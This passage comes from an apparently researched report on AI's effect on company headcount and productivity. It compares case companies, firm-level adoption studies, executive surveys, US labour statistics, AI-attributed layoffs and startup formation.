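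Lovable, which made headlines when it had 45 employees, thus hired almost in proportion as it grew. Its customers still build the apps themselves with its AI, as Gamma's customers do with presentations, so the extra staff were not hired to produce more apps. A company with many more customers needs people for security, sales to large firms, legal work and support, and some of these jobs hardly exist in a company of 45. Lovable may also have hired ahead of growth, as well-funded startups tend to do.

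A company can have high revenue per employee at one moment without having a low headcount elasticity, as Lovable did. This is a reason to be careful with lists of tiny companies with very high revenue.

### What a few chosen companies can show

The table puts the four companies on the same basis. Output means gross profit for Block and revenue for the others.

| Company and period | Output | Headcount | Headcount elasticity |
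|---|---|---|---|
| Block, third quarter 2025 to third quarter 2026 | × 1.22 | × 0.6 | negative |
| Klarna, 2022 to late 2025 | × 2 | × 0.53 | negative |
| Anthropic, first half 2025 to first half 2026 | × 14 | about × 2.7 | 0.37 |
| Lovable | × 4 | × 3.2 | 0.85 |

The two companies that shrank were established businesses that had grown quickly before 2022 and could lose people they had hired then. Neither can keep halving its staff every few years, so the negative elasticities reflect a one-time move to a lower level of staffing and are of little use for predicting how many people either company will need for its next 20% of growth. The two companies that started with few people hired many more as they grew.

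Still, Block and Klarna show that a payments company can grow at a healthy rate with far fewer direct employees, for at least three years in Klarna's case. Either company is a counterexample to the view that coordination or slow steps force every growing firm to hire. Block is stronger evidence because its headcount had once grown about as fast as its gross profit, so its digital products alone did not guarantee growth without hiring.

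These companies' results don't show how common such cases are. The companies are famous because their figures are extreme, and some companies would have extreme figures even if AI did nothing. Suppose AI has no effect on any of 1,000 companies, and revenue per employee at each changes for other reasons, by an amount that follows a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The top three would typically each gain more than 50%. If those three also used AI, as nearly all large companies now do, their executives could sincerely credit it with the result.

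Failures are harder to find than successes, because a company that cuts too many people, loses customers and quietly hires again has little reason to publish its revenue per employee. Klarna's problems with service quality became known largely because its chief executive talked about them. A list of companies that advertise their success with AI leaves out most of those that tried the same thing and gave up.

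All four also sell digital services, where one more customer needs little extra work. Two lend money, and the other two sell AI while demand for it is growing very fast. A hospital, a builder or a hotel chain has none of these advantages. Growth without hiring would appear first in businesses like these four, so the average firm could probably achieve less with the same tools than these examples suggest.

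A fairer test would follow a group of companies chosen before their results were known, such as every payments company listed on a stock exchange at the end of 2022, including those that later failed. A prediction Dorsey made in February 2026 could serve as a broader test. He said that within a year most companies would reach the same conclusion as Block and make similar structural changes.

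## What happened to headcount across firms that adopted AI

Several research teams have followed thousands of firms, including many with unimpressive results. They disagree about whether firms that adopt AI end up with more staff or fewer. In one large US sample, the heaviest users of AI had about 10% more staff than similar firms that adopted it later. In Denmark, headcount at firms that adopted AI early had fallen about 11% relative to other firms by late 2025.

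### Adopters were already growing faster

Firms choose whether to use AI, and those that do already differ from the rest before they adopt it, which economists call the selection problem. In the US sample that Kharazian and colleagues assembled from payment records, the median adopter grew its headcount by 6.0% in the year before adoption, while the median firm that never adopted grew by 1.6% in the year to December 2024. If AI had no effect on headcount and both firms kept growing at these rates, the adopter's headcount would grow about 9 percentage points more over two years, and anyone simply comparing the two would wrongly attribute the whole difference to AI.

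Adopters and other firms differed in funding and industry as well as growth. About a third of the adopters had venture capital backing, compared with a tenth of the others. More than half were in information, finance or professional services, compared with a quarter of the others.

Researchers can reduce the problem by comparing adopters with firms that adopted later, with non-adopters of similar size and past growth, or with each adopter's own earlier trend. These methods account for lasting differences between firms, but not for an event that leads a firm to adopt AI and changes its hiring at the same time. A startup that has just raised money may buy AI tools and hire ten people in the same month, which makes AI appear to have increased hiring. AI can also appear to have reduced hiring when a company that plans to cut costs starts telling investors about AI just as it stops recruiting.

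### Heavy spenders hired more

Kharazian and colleagues linked Ramp's payment records to monthly headcounts that Revelio Labs estimates from online professional profiles. Their sample covers 21,559 US firms from January 2021 to February 2026. They count a firm as an adopter once it has paid AI suppliers at least $100 a month for three consecutive months, and they date adoption from the first of those months. This rule leaves out one-off experiments by single employees.

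The researchers then divided the 5,633 adopters by how much they spent on AI per employee in those first three months. Roughly the top third, the heavy spenders, averaged $33.67 a month, and the rest averaged $2.78. According to Kharazian, the heavy spenders tended to use several models and to buy coding agents, while lighter spenders mostly had simple chat subscriptions. Each adopter's comparison group consisted of firms in the same spending group that would adopt later but had not done so yet, with an adjustment for sector. The table shows how adopters' headcount differed from that of the comparison group, on average over the two years after adoption:

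| Staff | Heavy spenders | Lighter spenders |
|---|---|---|
| All | +10.2% | −0.6% |
| Entry-level | +12.0% | −1.7% |
| Sales | +10.3% | −0.5% |
| Engineering | +7.3% | −0.4% |
| Customer service | +6.3% | −2.0% |

None of the differences for lighter spenders is statistically distinguishable from zero. For heavy spenders, the margin of error on total headcount runs from about 5% to 15%. The gap grew slowly, from almost nothing in the month of adoption to 7% after six months and 21% after a year. The estimate reaches 57% by the end of the second year, but few firms had used AI for that long, and an effect that large is hard to attribute to AI alone.

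The entry-level share of the workforce also rose by 1.1 percentage points at heavy spenders, while the share of managers and other senior staff fell by 1.5 points. One would expect the opposite if these firms were using AI to replace junior staff. Kharazian thinks they were looking for people who already knew how to use AI well, who are often recent graduates.

### Whether AI caused the hiring

The comparison with later adopters removes much, but not all, of the selection problem. In three of the eleven pre-adoption months the researchers checked, heavy spenders' headcount already differed measurably from that of their comparison group. Compared with firms that never adopted, headcount was 12.6% higher at heavy spenders and 6.5% higher at light spenders. Kharazian and colleagues give these figures little weight because the groups' headcounts had already followed different trends for most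 of the year before adoption.

The gains also came mainly from the information sector, which includes software, internet and media companies. Heavy spenders there had 13.4% more staff, with no sign of a difference before adoption. The estimate for professional and technical services was about 7%, too imprecise to distinguish from zero. It was slightly negative in finance and close to zero in most of the rest of the economy. Kharazian and colleagues suggest that AI makes a software company's main product cheaper to produce, which makes it worth expanding the whole firm. But young software companies are also the firms most likely to raise money and then spend it on tools and new staff at the same time.

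That second explanation is hard to dismiss because early AI spending was small compared with the cost of extra staff. The average heavy spender had 27 employees, so its early AI bill was about $900 a month, or $11,000 a year. A 10% rise in headcount at such a firm is nearly three people, who would cost about $340,000 a year at the average salary in this group. An AI bill of that size may simply be a sign of an ambitious firm with money to spend, although AI can be worth much more than it costs, and spending rose after the first few months.

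The estimates may also leave out some firms that shrank badly or closed, because a firm drops out in any month when it spends less than $5,000 through Ramp or has fewer than five staff. And if early adopters took business from rivals in the comparison group, the gap between the two groups overstates how much AI added to employment.

The study's biggest limitation on the question of growth without hiring is that it doesn't measure output. Ramp's records cover firms' purchases but not their sales, so the study cannot show whether staff grew more slowly than sales. If AI did raise headcount by 10.2%, a firm whose sales grew by 30% would have 18% more revenue per employee, while one whose sales stayed flat would have 9% less. The study is still good evidence against the idea that heavy use of AI usually leads small technology firms to reduce headcount.

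### Listed companies slowed their hiring after 2022

*Corporate AI Adoption and Firm-level Outcomes* (Rice and Guerrini, 2026) uses company accounts to track revenue and headcount at 13,331 listed companies around the world from 2010 to 2025. It identifies adopters from earnings calls, the quarterly meetings in which managers discuss results with analysts. The study used a language model to classify every sentence about AI by whether it showed that the company was actually using or investing in the technology. "AI is top of mind for everyone today" did not count, but a haulage company's mention of its new AI models for planning freight did. The model's classifications matched those of human readers on 87% of 500 test sentences.

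A company became an adopter once it had described real use in two quarters running. Rice and Guerrini, who work at the Central Bank of Ireland and the European Central Bank, paired each of 1,296 adopters with a company in the same sector that never adopted and that had similar size, growth and profit margins. They then estimated how adoption changed annual growth, in percentage points, before and after ChatGPT's release in late 2022:

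| Annual growth in | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT | Margin of error, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headcount | −0.3 | −0.7 | −1.3 to −0.1 |
| Revenue | −1.8 | +0.7 | −0.9 to +2.4 |
| Revenue per employee | −1.4 | +1.6 | −0.1 to +3.3 |

Before ChatGPT, firms that adopted AI kept their staff while their revenue growth slowed, which resembles the first part of the J-curve. Afterwards, their headcount grew more slowly while their revenue held up. This is what people who expect growth without hiring would predict, but the pattern is weak. Headcount growth that is 0.7 points a year slower leaves a company with about 2% fewer staff after three years than it would otherwise have had, and the margin of error for the rise in revenue per employee just includes zero.

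The estimates also depend on the method. In a March 2026 version, Rice and Guerrini counted a company as an adopter after a single mention. They found that headcount growth slowed by 1.1 points a year over the whole period, with no clear change in revenue per employee. Among companies that first adopted in 2023 or later, the slowdown was 1.7 points. The later figure of 0.7 covers the period after late 2022 and includes companies that had adopted years earlier, so it is not a correction of the 1.7. The evidence that headcount growth slowed is therefore stronger than the evidence for how much it slowed.

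In the March version, adopters' headcount growth appeared to slow by only 0.2 points without matching, which is indistinguishable from zero. Adopters had been growing faster to begin with, and this selection effect hid the slowdown.

Matching can't rule out that these companies were already planning to cut costs. Rice and Guerrini acknowledge that interest rates rose after 2022 and that many technology companies cut back after hiring too many people in the pandemic. But when they left out US technology companies, the slowdown over the whole period shrank only from about 0.95 to 0.76 points, so the technology slump explains little of it. The slowdown was clearest at mid-sized companies, at 1.9 points a year. At the largest companies it was about half a point and could be zero, which is a little surprising because executives at large firms expect AI to reduce their staff more than other executives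 do.

### Two Danish studies, two answers

Denmark's official records cover every employee's pay and hours each month, so researchers there don't have to rely on online profiles or company reports. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) links these records to a survey of 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 occupations where chatbots should matter most, including software developers, customer support staff and office clerks. The March 2026 version follows employment up to December 2024. An earlier version was titled *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*.

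Humlum and Vestergaard compared workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots with those that did not, before and after ChatGPT appeared. Total hours worked did not diverge, and the estimates rule out an effect larger than 2% in either direction. The share of early-career workers did not change, nor did the rates at which jobs appeared and disappeared. The results were the same at workplaces that also supplied their own chatbot and trained people to use it.

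In the survey, about 85% of chatbot users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks. At workplaces with active AI policies, about 17% of users had taken on new tasks, such as checking AI's output or writing rules for its use. Employers therefore seem to have rearranged work without changing how much labour they used. The researchers could not tell whether the rearranged work produced more, because they had no data on firms' revenue after 2022. Their employment data also end before AI agents could do a day's work on their own.

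*AI Adoption and Firm Size*, a September 2026 paper by Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, economists at Denmark's central bank, reported a very different result. It used an official survey to identify firms that first used AI in 2023, then compared each firm's employment through late 2025 with its earlier path. After two years, employment at adopters had fallen 6% further behind its earlier path than employment at non-adopters had, and by late 2025 the gap was 11%.

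The whole gap came from adopters with fewer than 100 full-time staff, which hired fewer people but did not lay off more. Employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell 25% below trend, compared with 7% in other occupations, while wages were unaffected. Weak sales alone would probably have affected both kinds of job more evenly, so the difference is good evidence that AI contributed to the decline.

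The size of the gap is less certain, because fast-growing young firms tend to slow down as they get bigger. Suppose a small firm was growing by 20% a year when it adopted AI, and its growth then fell to 14%. After two years it would be about 10% smaller than if it had kept growing by 20%, even if AI had no effect. Subtracting the shortfall at non-adopters corrects for this only if those firms had been growing about as fast as the adopters.

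Timing probably explains part of the disagreement between the two Danish studies. The gap Bonin and colleagues found was still widening in 2025 and would have been smaller in December 2024, when the other study ends. The studies also define adoption differently, and a workplace that tells its staff to try a chatbot may have changed much less than a firm that reported using AI in its business as early as 2023.

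### What executives have seen and what they expect

Asking executives about AI's effects doesn't require a comparison group, but it relies on them knowing what their headcount would have been without AI. Yotzov and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives and found that over 90% saw no effect on employment. They also estimated the size of the effects by assigning a value to each answer. Across the four countries, the average effect on employment over three years was almost exactly zero, ranging from −0.14% in Britain to +0.32% in Australia. The average gain in sales per employee was 0.29%.

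The share of businesses telling the US Census Bureau that AI had not changed their employment has hardly moved as AI has spread. It was 94.6% when the bureau first asked, in the winter of 2023–24, and 95.7% two years later, as Tabarrok notes.

The executives' answers conflict less with the payment study than they appear to. Only about 8% of the firms in that study were heavy spenders, and the other adopters showed no measurable change. If AI affected hiring only at such heavy spenders, more than nine in ten executives could truthfully report no effect.

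The executives expected larger effects over the following three years. On average, they thought AI would raise sales per employee by 1.4% and output by 0.8%, and lower employment by 0.7%. US executives expected sales per employee to rise by about 2.3% and employment to fall by 1.2%, while British executives expected a 1.9% rise in sales per employee and a 1.4% fall in employment. Less than a year before, in early 2025, British executives had expected employment to fall by only 0.8%. Executives at larger firms expected bigger cuts, as Baslandze and colleagues also found.

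Some of the British executives who expected cuts said how they would make them. About two thirds of the reduction would come from hiring fewer people, and the rest from more people leaving. This would let a firm grow without layoffs, and it matches what Bonin and colleagues found at small Danish firms.

Executives in these surveys have a good record of forecasting their own sales and staff a year ahead. This only partly supports their estimates of AI's effect, because a firm can check its forecast of total headcount but not what headcount would have been without AI. US employees who answered the same questions expected AI to increase employment at their firms by 0.5%. The executives' forecast probably deserves more weight because they decide on hiring, though they may have been influenced by what other executives say in public.

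### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies cover different firms. A software startup with 27 employees can appear in the payment study but not in a study of listed companies. A large retailer that mentions AI on two earnings calls counts as an adopter for Rice and Guerrini, even if it spends very little on AI per employee. A Danish law firm that encourages its staff to use a free chatbot counts as an adopter for Humlum and Vestergaard, but its chatbot use would not appear in payment records.

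These firms also differ in how much they can grow. A young software company may have more potential customers than it can serve, and AI lets it reach them sooner. An established company with a steady market is more likely to use the gain to spend less on recruitment. But firm size alone can't explain the different results, because small firms hired more in the US payment data and less in the Danish records. The US firms that spent heavily were mostly in technology-related sectors and growing fast, while a typical small Danish adopter may have had less new business to win. The different comparison groups could also explain much of the difference.

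The likely biases also run in opposite directions. Firms buy more AI tools when they are expanding, so measures based on spending tend to pick out firms that are about to hire. Measures based on earnings calls may pick out firms that are about to hold back on hiring, because managers have more reason to talk to investors about AI when they are trying to show that they control costs. This second bias does not always appear. Yu and colleagues used annual reports and found more staff at technology companies that relied on AI, but they did not match companies on earlier growth.

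AI also changed during the period. Most of the data in all these studies comes from before agents could reliably finish long tasks, and the studies with the latest data cover only a few quarters of such use. The widening gap in Denmark and the turn in Rice and Guerrini's results after 2022 suggest that effects on hiring may grow as AI improves. The gap also widened in the payment data, but upwards.

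### What the results imply for headcount elasticity

To put the studies on one scale, take a firm that would have increased both its output and its headcount by 10% without AI, a headcount elasticity of 1. The table applies each study's estimate to that firm. For Rice and Guerrini it uses three years of their results after ChatGPT:

| Study | Headcount growth | Output growth | Headcount elasticity |
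|---|---|---|---|
| Kharazian and colleagues, heavy spenders | 21% | not measured | below 1 only if output grew by more than 21% |
| Kharazian and colleagues, lighter spenders | 9% | not measured | below 1 if output grew by more than 9% |
| Rice and Guerrini | 8% | 12% | about 0.6 |
| Humlum and Vestergaard (hours) | 8–12% | not measured | about 1 if AI did not change output |
| Bonin and colleagues | −2% | not part of the estimate | negative if output grew at all |
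| Yotzov and colleagues, past three years | 10% | 10.3% | 0.97 |
| Yotzov and colleagues, next three years | 9.2% | 10.9% | 0.85 |

Only the 0.6 figure comes from accounts showing both staff and sales, and it is uncertain because part of the drop from 1 depends on extra revenue that may not exist. If AI left revenue unchanged, the elasticity would be about 0.8, and the margin of error on headcount alone would allow anything from about 0.6 to nearly 1. The same calculation using US executives' forecasts gives slightly under 0.8.

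Among firms that spend heavily on AI, headcount could grow faster or slower than sales. A startup that hires ahead of its sales, as Lovable may have done, would see headcount grow faster than sales for a year or two. If the sales arrive, headcount could then grow much more slowly than sales.

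## What labour-market data show, and how much is due to AI

In the United States, output is rising much faster than hours worked, as it would if many firms were growing with few new staff. Businesses outside farming produce about three quarters of the country's gross domestic product (GDP). In the year to the third quarter of 2026, their output grew by 2.6% and their hours worked by 0.2%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). But the gap was even wider in 2024, when AI could do much less.

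### Output outgrew hours before AI agents arrived

The table combines the December edition of BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026) with annual averages that BLS published in March. The last column is a headcount elasticity for the whole business sector, with hours worked in place of headcount:

| Period | Output | Hours worked | Output per hour | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | +3.1% | +1.1% | +2.0% | 0.35 |
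| 2024 | +2.9% | 0.0% | +3.0% | 0 |
| 2025 | +2.6% | +0.4% | +2.2% | 0.15 |
| Year to third quarter of 2026 | +2.6% | +0.2% | +2.4% | 0.08 |
| Average year since the end of 2019 | +2.7% | +0.4% | +2.3% | 0.15 |

The elasticity for 2025 equals the average since the end of 2019, three years before ChatGPT appeared. AI is therefore unlikely to be the main reason the US economy grows with so little extra labour, unless an earlier cause faded just as AI's effect grew. Productivity growth of 2.3% a year is faster than the 1.5% from 2007 to 2019, but close to the average of 2.2% since 1947.

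Productivity growth in a single quarter is a poor guide to the trend. In the third quarter of 2026 productivity rose at an annual rate of 4.9%, the fastest since 2020, while hours did not rise at all. Mutikani (2026), in *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher*, suggests this could explain why employers added only 63,000 jobs a month. Yet the same data imply that productivity grew at a rate of only about 1.3% over the previous autumn and winter. BLS also revises its figures heavily. In March it put growth in the third quarter of 2025 at 5.2%, but it must have lowered that figure since, because 4.9% is now the highest since 2020.

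BLS has revised its job counts even more. It first estimated that employers added 584,000 jobs in 2025, then cut this to 181,000. The figure for 2024 was 1.46 million. Hiring then picked up a little, according to BLS's *Payroll employment increased by 885,000 from October 2025 to October 2026*. That is growth of about 0.5%. The following month, BLS took 78,000 jobs off its September and October figures and reported a loss of 6,000 for November, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). BLS could still revise the 2026 figures as much as it did those for 2025.

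### Brynjolfsson, Slok and the productivity of 2025

The revision to the 2025 job count started a public dispute about AI. Erik Brynjolfsson, one of the economists behind the J-curve, argued in the Financial Times in February 2026 that the United States had produced more with far fewer new workers than previously thought. He estimated that productivity grew about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double its 1.4% average over the past decade. *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reports that he saw this as the start of a "harvest phase", in which firms gain from earlier investment in AI. He added that it would take several more periods of growth to confirm a trend.

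Some of the numbers behind this argument now look weaker. The revision removed about 403,000 jobs, or about 0.25% of US employment, which alone raises productivity growth by only about 0.25 percentage points. Brynjolfsson also relied on an early estimate that GDP was growing at an annual rate of 3.7% in the fourth quarter of 2025. A chart in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) now shows 0.2% for that quarter. That difference of 3.5 percentage points in one quarter's annual rate takes almost 0.9 points off growth for the year. Part of the difference probably reflects the federal shutdown that autumn, which would reduce GDP more than business output.

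The official estimate of productivity growth in 2025 depends on the method. BLS's March figures show growth of 2.2% from the 2024 average to the 2025 average, and 2.8% from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025. Measured by annual averages, productivity grew 0.8 percentage points faster than Brynjolfsson's ten-year average, rather than 1.3 points faster.

That February, Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, wrote that "AI is everywhere except in the incoming macroeconomic data". He saw no sign of it in employment, productivity or inflation, or in the profit margins of large companies outside the seven biggest technology stocks. He acknowledged that a J-curve might explain the delay.

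By November 2026 Slok was crediting AI investment with about 1.3 percentage points of recent US growth, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026). This doesn't mean he had come to share Brynjolfsson's view, because building a data centre adds to GDP whether or not it ever makes office workers faster. Even the contribution from investment is disputed. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's economic model and found that the building boom had raised GDP by only about 0.3%, because the United States imports most of the equipment. Including the accompanying rise in share prices brought the effect to 0.6%.

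On productivity, Furman thinks a small gain from AI is starting to appear "if you squint". In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Imas at first found no sign of AI in national statistics, but changed position in March 2026 after seeing one in the revised data. Federal Reserve staff economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) remain doubtful. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, they judge that AI's effect on productivity is small so far and that most of the recent improvement began before generative AI spread. They finished most of their analysis in June, before the strong third quarter.

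The AI gains that executives report would also explain only part of the extra growth. In the survey by Baslandze and colleagues, the implied gain in revenue per employee from AI was 0.6% for 2025, which would explain half to three quarters of the extra growth. The larger survey by Yotzov and colleagues found an average gain in sales per employee of 0.29% over three years, or about 0.1% a year, which would explain at most about an eighth.

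The strongest evidence for an effect from AI comes from the information sector, which includes data centres. Output per worker there rose by 13.7% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026). The figure for the whole economy was 2.2%. The sector has long been ahead, with growth of 7.7% a year since 2010, so the latest rise is about six percentage points above its earlier pace. If the sector produces between 5% and 6% of US output, the extra growth adds roughly 0.3 points to national productivity growth.

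Some of the rise in output per worker may have little to do with faster work. A new data centre needs few staff, so output per worker rises when customers buy more computing, as it did at Anthropic. The sector employs only 1.8% of US workers, so even a complete halt in its hiring would not explain most of the slowdown in national job growth.

### A shortage of workers

Employers may have hired few people because few were available. The US labour force shrank by a million over the year to November 2026, and unemployment that month was only 4.0% (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics, whom Rainey quotes, argues that the economy can't create many jobs because most people who want one already have one.

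Unemployment and wages help to distinguish the effects of AI from those of a worker shortage. If AI had sharply reduced the demand for labour, unemployment would normally have risen. It has stayed low, which favours a shortage. But a shortage should also have made employers bid up wages, and hourly wages rose by only 3% over the year while prices rose by 3.7%. Both causes may have contributed, along with high interest rates, which CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) gives as a reason for employers' caution.

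A shortage of workers can explain weak hiring but not why output kept growing. Each hour of work produced more. AI could be the reason, but so could new equipment or the pressure a shortage puts on firms to find savings they had ignored. If that pressure matters most, firms use AI because they can't hire, and AI isn't the main cause of weak hiring.

The national total also combines industries with different hiring trends. From January to September 2025, health care and hospitality added 690,000 jobs, while employment in all other industries fell by about 6,000, according to Bloomberg Law's *Just Two Sectors Account for 100% of US Job Growth in 2025* (2025). Those figures came before the large downward revision, so the other industries may have lost more jobs than this. Much of the rest of the economy was therefore growing without adding workers. That group includes the office industries that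 use AI most, but also factories and government departments that were cutting jobs for other reasons.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

AI could substantially change one group's job prospects without moving national averages. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) tracks employment by age using monthly records from ADP, the largest US payroll processor, which cover millions of workers. It sorts occupations into five groups by how much of the work AI could help with. After late 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs, such as software development and customer service, fell by about 16% relative to the least exposed jobs. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew, and pay hardly changed. The losses were mostly in occupations where people hand whole tasks to AI rather than use it as an aid.

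The 16% estimate measures the fall in exposed jobs relative to other jobs at the same firm, so it excludes the effect of anything that hits a whole firm in a given month. If a company loses a big customer and cuts young programmers and young warehouse staff by 10% each, those cuts add nothing to the estimate.

A fall of this size would be hard to see in national totals. Suppose 8% of US workers are aged 22 to 25 and a fifth of those are in the most exposed jobs. A 16% fall in that group's employment would then remove about 0.26% of all jobs, or about 400,000, over nearly three years. Some of those young people will have found other work, so the effect on total employment would be smaller.

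Critics have objected that other factors affected the same jobs at about the same time. The Federal Reserve began to raise interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and advertisements for software jobs started to fall that year. Technology companies had also hired far too many people during the pandemic. Young people suffer most from any hiring freeze, because they are the ones looking for a first job.

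Brynjolfsson and his co-authors reply that the pattern remains when they leave out technology firms or jobs that people can do from home. Comparing jobs within a firm also removes much of the effect of interest rates, since higher rates make borrowing more expensive for the whole firm. Rate rises also usually hit construction and heavy manufacturing hardest, and few people in those industries work in the jobs most exposed to AI. These replies address over-hiring at technology companies better than they address the possibility that higher rates led firms of all kinds to postpone software projects in particular. A bank that shelves a new app needs fewer junior programmers but as many cashiers as before, which would look the same in the data as an effect of AI.

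Research from 2026 has not settled how much AI is affecting employment. Carollo and colleagues accept that AI is having some effect on early-career workers and a few narrow occupations, but call the effects on the labour market as a whole "small and somewhat mixed". Humlum and Vestergaard found no change in the share of early-career staff at Danish workplaces that encouraged chatbot use. In the Ramp data, entry-level employment rose at the firms that spent the most on AI. ADP's records cover many more established employers than Ramp's, so AI could be reducing junior hiring at typical firms while the most ambitious firms hire more junior staff.

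A firm can hold its headcount flat without layoffs by hiring fewer junior staff. For example, suppose a firm has 1,000 employees and 100 leave each year. To grow output by 5% with no change in output per employee, it would need to hire 150 people, say 60 with experience and 90 new graduates. If AI lets each employee produce 5% more, it needs only 100 hires. It may still want the 60 experienced people, who do work that AI can't yet do, which leaves room for 40 graduates. Headcount stays at 1,000, while junior hiring falls by 56%.

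A modest productivity gain can cause a large drop in junior hiring because all of the adjustment falls on junior hires. The effect of AI might therefore appear in young workers' employment years before it appears in total employment. The firm also trains 50 fewer people a year. It can make up for that later by recruiting experienced staff from other employers, but only if those employers kept training graduates.

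### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

Companies attributed 208,000 US layoffs to AI from May 2023 to October 2026, according to a Goldman Sachs count reported in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month. US employers lay off or discharge around 1.7 million people in an ordinary month, or about 71 million over the same 42 months, so companies attributed about 0.3% of the total to AI.

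That comparison may understate AI's importance, because the 71 million include seasonal workers and people dismissed for poor work. Announced job cuts are a better comparison. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted about 1.2 million of them in 2025, and employers gave AI as the reason for about 55,000, or less than 5%. Cuts attributed to AI have probably become more frequent since. Challenger counted about 72,000 of them from 2023 through 2025, so if Goldman counted in a similar way, about 136,000 of its 208,000 came in the first ten months of 2026, about three times the monthly rate of 2025.

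These counts rely on the reasons employers give, and employers can exaggerate AI's part in layoffs for the same reasons as in a hiring slowdown. Suppose a firm needs 10% fewer people because of weak sales and 2% fewer because of AI. If it announces a 12% cut and attributes all of it to AI, the count overstates AI's part sixfold. Some firms also cut staff to pay for chips and data centres, or because of what they expect AI to do next year. In these cases AI led to the layoffs, but it is not yet doing the work of the people who were laid off.

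Other employers play down AI's role in job cuts, since blaming it can frighten the remaining staff and draw criticism from politicians. Block's February 2026 cut alone equals about 2% of Goldman's total, but a count based on employers' stated reasons might miss Block's November cuts, because the notice mentioned only "better tools".

Even if every employer were honest about its layoffs, the counts would leave out attrition and cuts to outside contractors. Firms may also lose customers to a rival that uses AI to charge less. When they cut jobs, they will correctly blame weak sales but miss the rival's use of AI as the underlying cause. The French robot study found losses of this kind at competitors of firms that had automated.

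Layoff counts also don't measure output, so they can't show whether firms are growing without hiring. A firm that lays off 500 people and attributes the cuts to AI may also be producing less. Layoff counts also leave out the jobs AI creates. In the same analysis, Goldman estimated that construction work linked to data centres employed 319,000 more people than the earlier trend implied. Most of those jobs will last only as long as the building boom, and they are at different firms from those cutting staff.

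### Smaller startups, but more of them

AI's effect on total employment also depends on how many new firms start. Two papers presented at conferences of the National Bureau of Economic Research, a US research organisation, measure AI's effect on the size and number of startups.

Gupta, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship*, followed 94,789 US startups founded between 2018 and 2021, with an average of 11 employees. They used the jobs each startup's staff held just before ChatGPT appeared to calculate the share of its work that generative AI could do. Employment then fell by 8% at startups where AI could do all of the work. At the average startup, AI could do 31% of the work, so if the effect is proportional, that startup lost about 2.5% of its staff, or roughly a quarter of one person.

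Output seems to have held up at the more exposed startups. They were 20% more likely to reach the top quarter for sales per employee, and contributions to shared code rose by 64% among those whose code Gupta and colleagues could trace. The startups shrank mainly because people, often junior staff, left or lost their jobs, whereas large companies mostly hired less. About half of the leavers took around six months longer to find work.

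Employment fell within two quarters of ChatGPT's release, when the tools were weak and investors were cutting back on young companies, which is a reason for some caution about attributing the fall to AI. Gupta and colleagues found similar results when they excluded technology firms, and found no sign that changes in funding explained them. This makes the funding slump a less likely cause but doesn't rule it out.

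Places and industries with more exposure to AI gained 6% more startups. Investors made more but smaller investments, and the average startup was 4% smaller. Jobs at the additional startups roughly replaced those lost at existing ones, so total startup employment was about what it would have been otherwise.

Bena, Bian and Giannetti (2026), in *Prompted to Start*, found a larger effect on new firms. They measured an industry's exposure to AI by how often people ask Anthropic's Claude for help with the tasks that industry's workers do. After ChatGPT's release, 20% more startups appeared in highly exposed industries than in less exposed ones, and employment in new firms there rose by 7%. These figures imply that the average new firm employed about 11% fewer people (1.07/1.20 ≈ 0.89).

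Bena and colleagues also report that exposed startups had 25% fewer employees, which would turn the 7% gain into a loss if it applied to all new firms. But the 25% figure comes from Crunchbase, a database mostly of companies hoping to attract investors, while the 7% comes from government records of all firms up to a year old. Startups that seek venture capital may have shrunk much more than new accountancy practices or design studios.

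The two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they count different firms. Gupta and colleagues include the jobs lost at startups that already existed, while Bena and colleagues count only the newest firms. Neither total includes large employers. If new firms employ 4% of an industry's workers, a 7% increase in their jobs adds about 0.3% to the industry's employment. Rice and Guerrini found a slowdown of 0.7 percentage points a year at listed companies that adopted AI, which would outweigh that gain within months if it spread to every established firm. The new firms would then have to grow to offset this, and how many staff they need as they grow will matter more for total employment than how many they start with.
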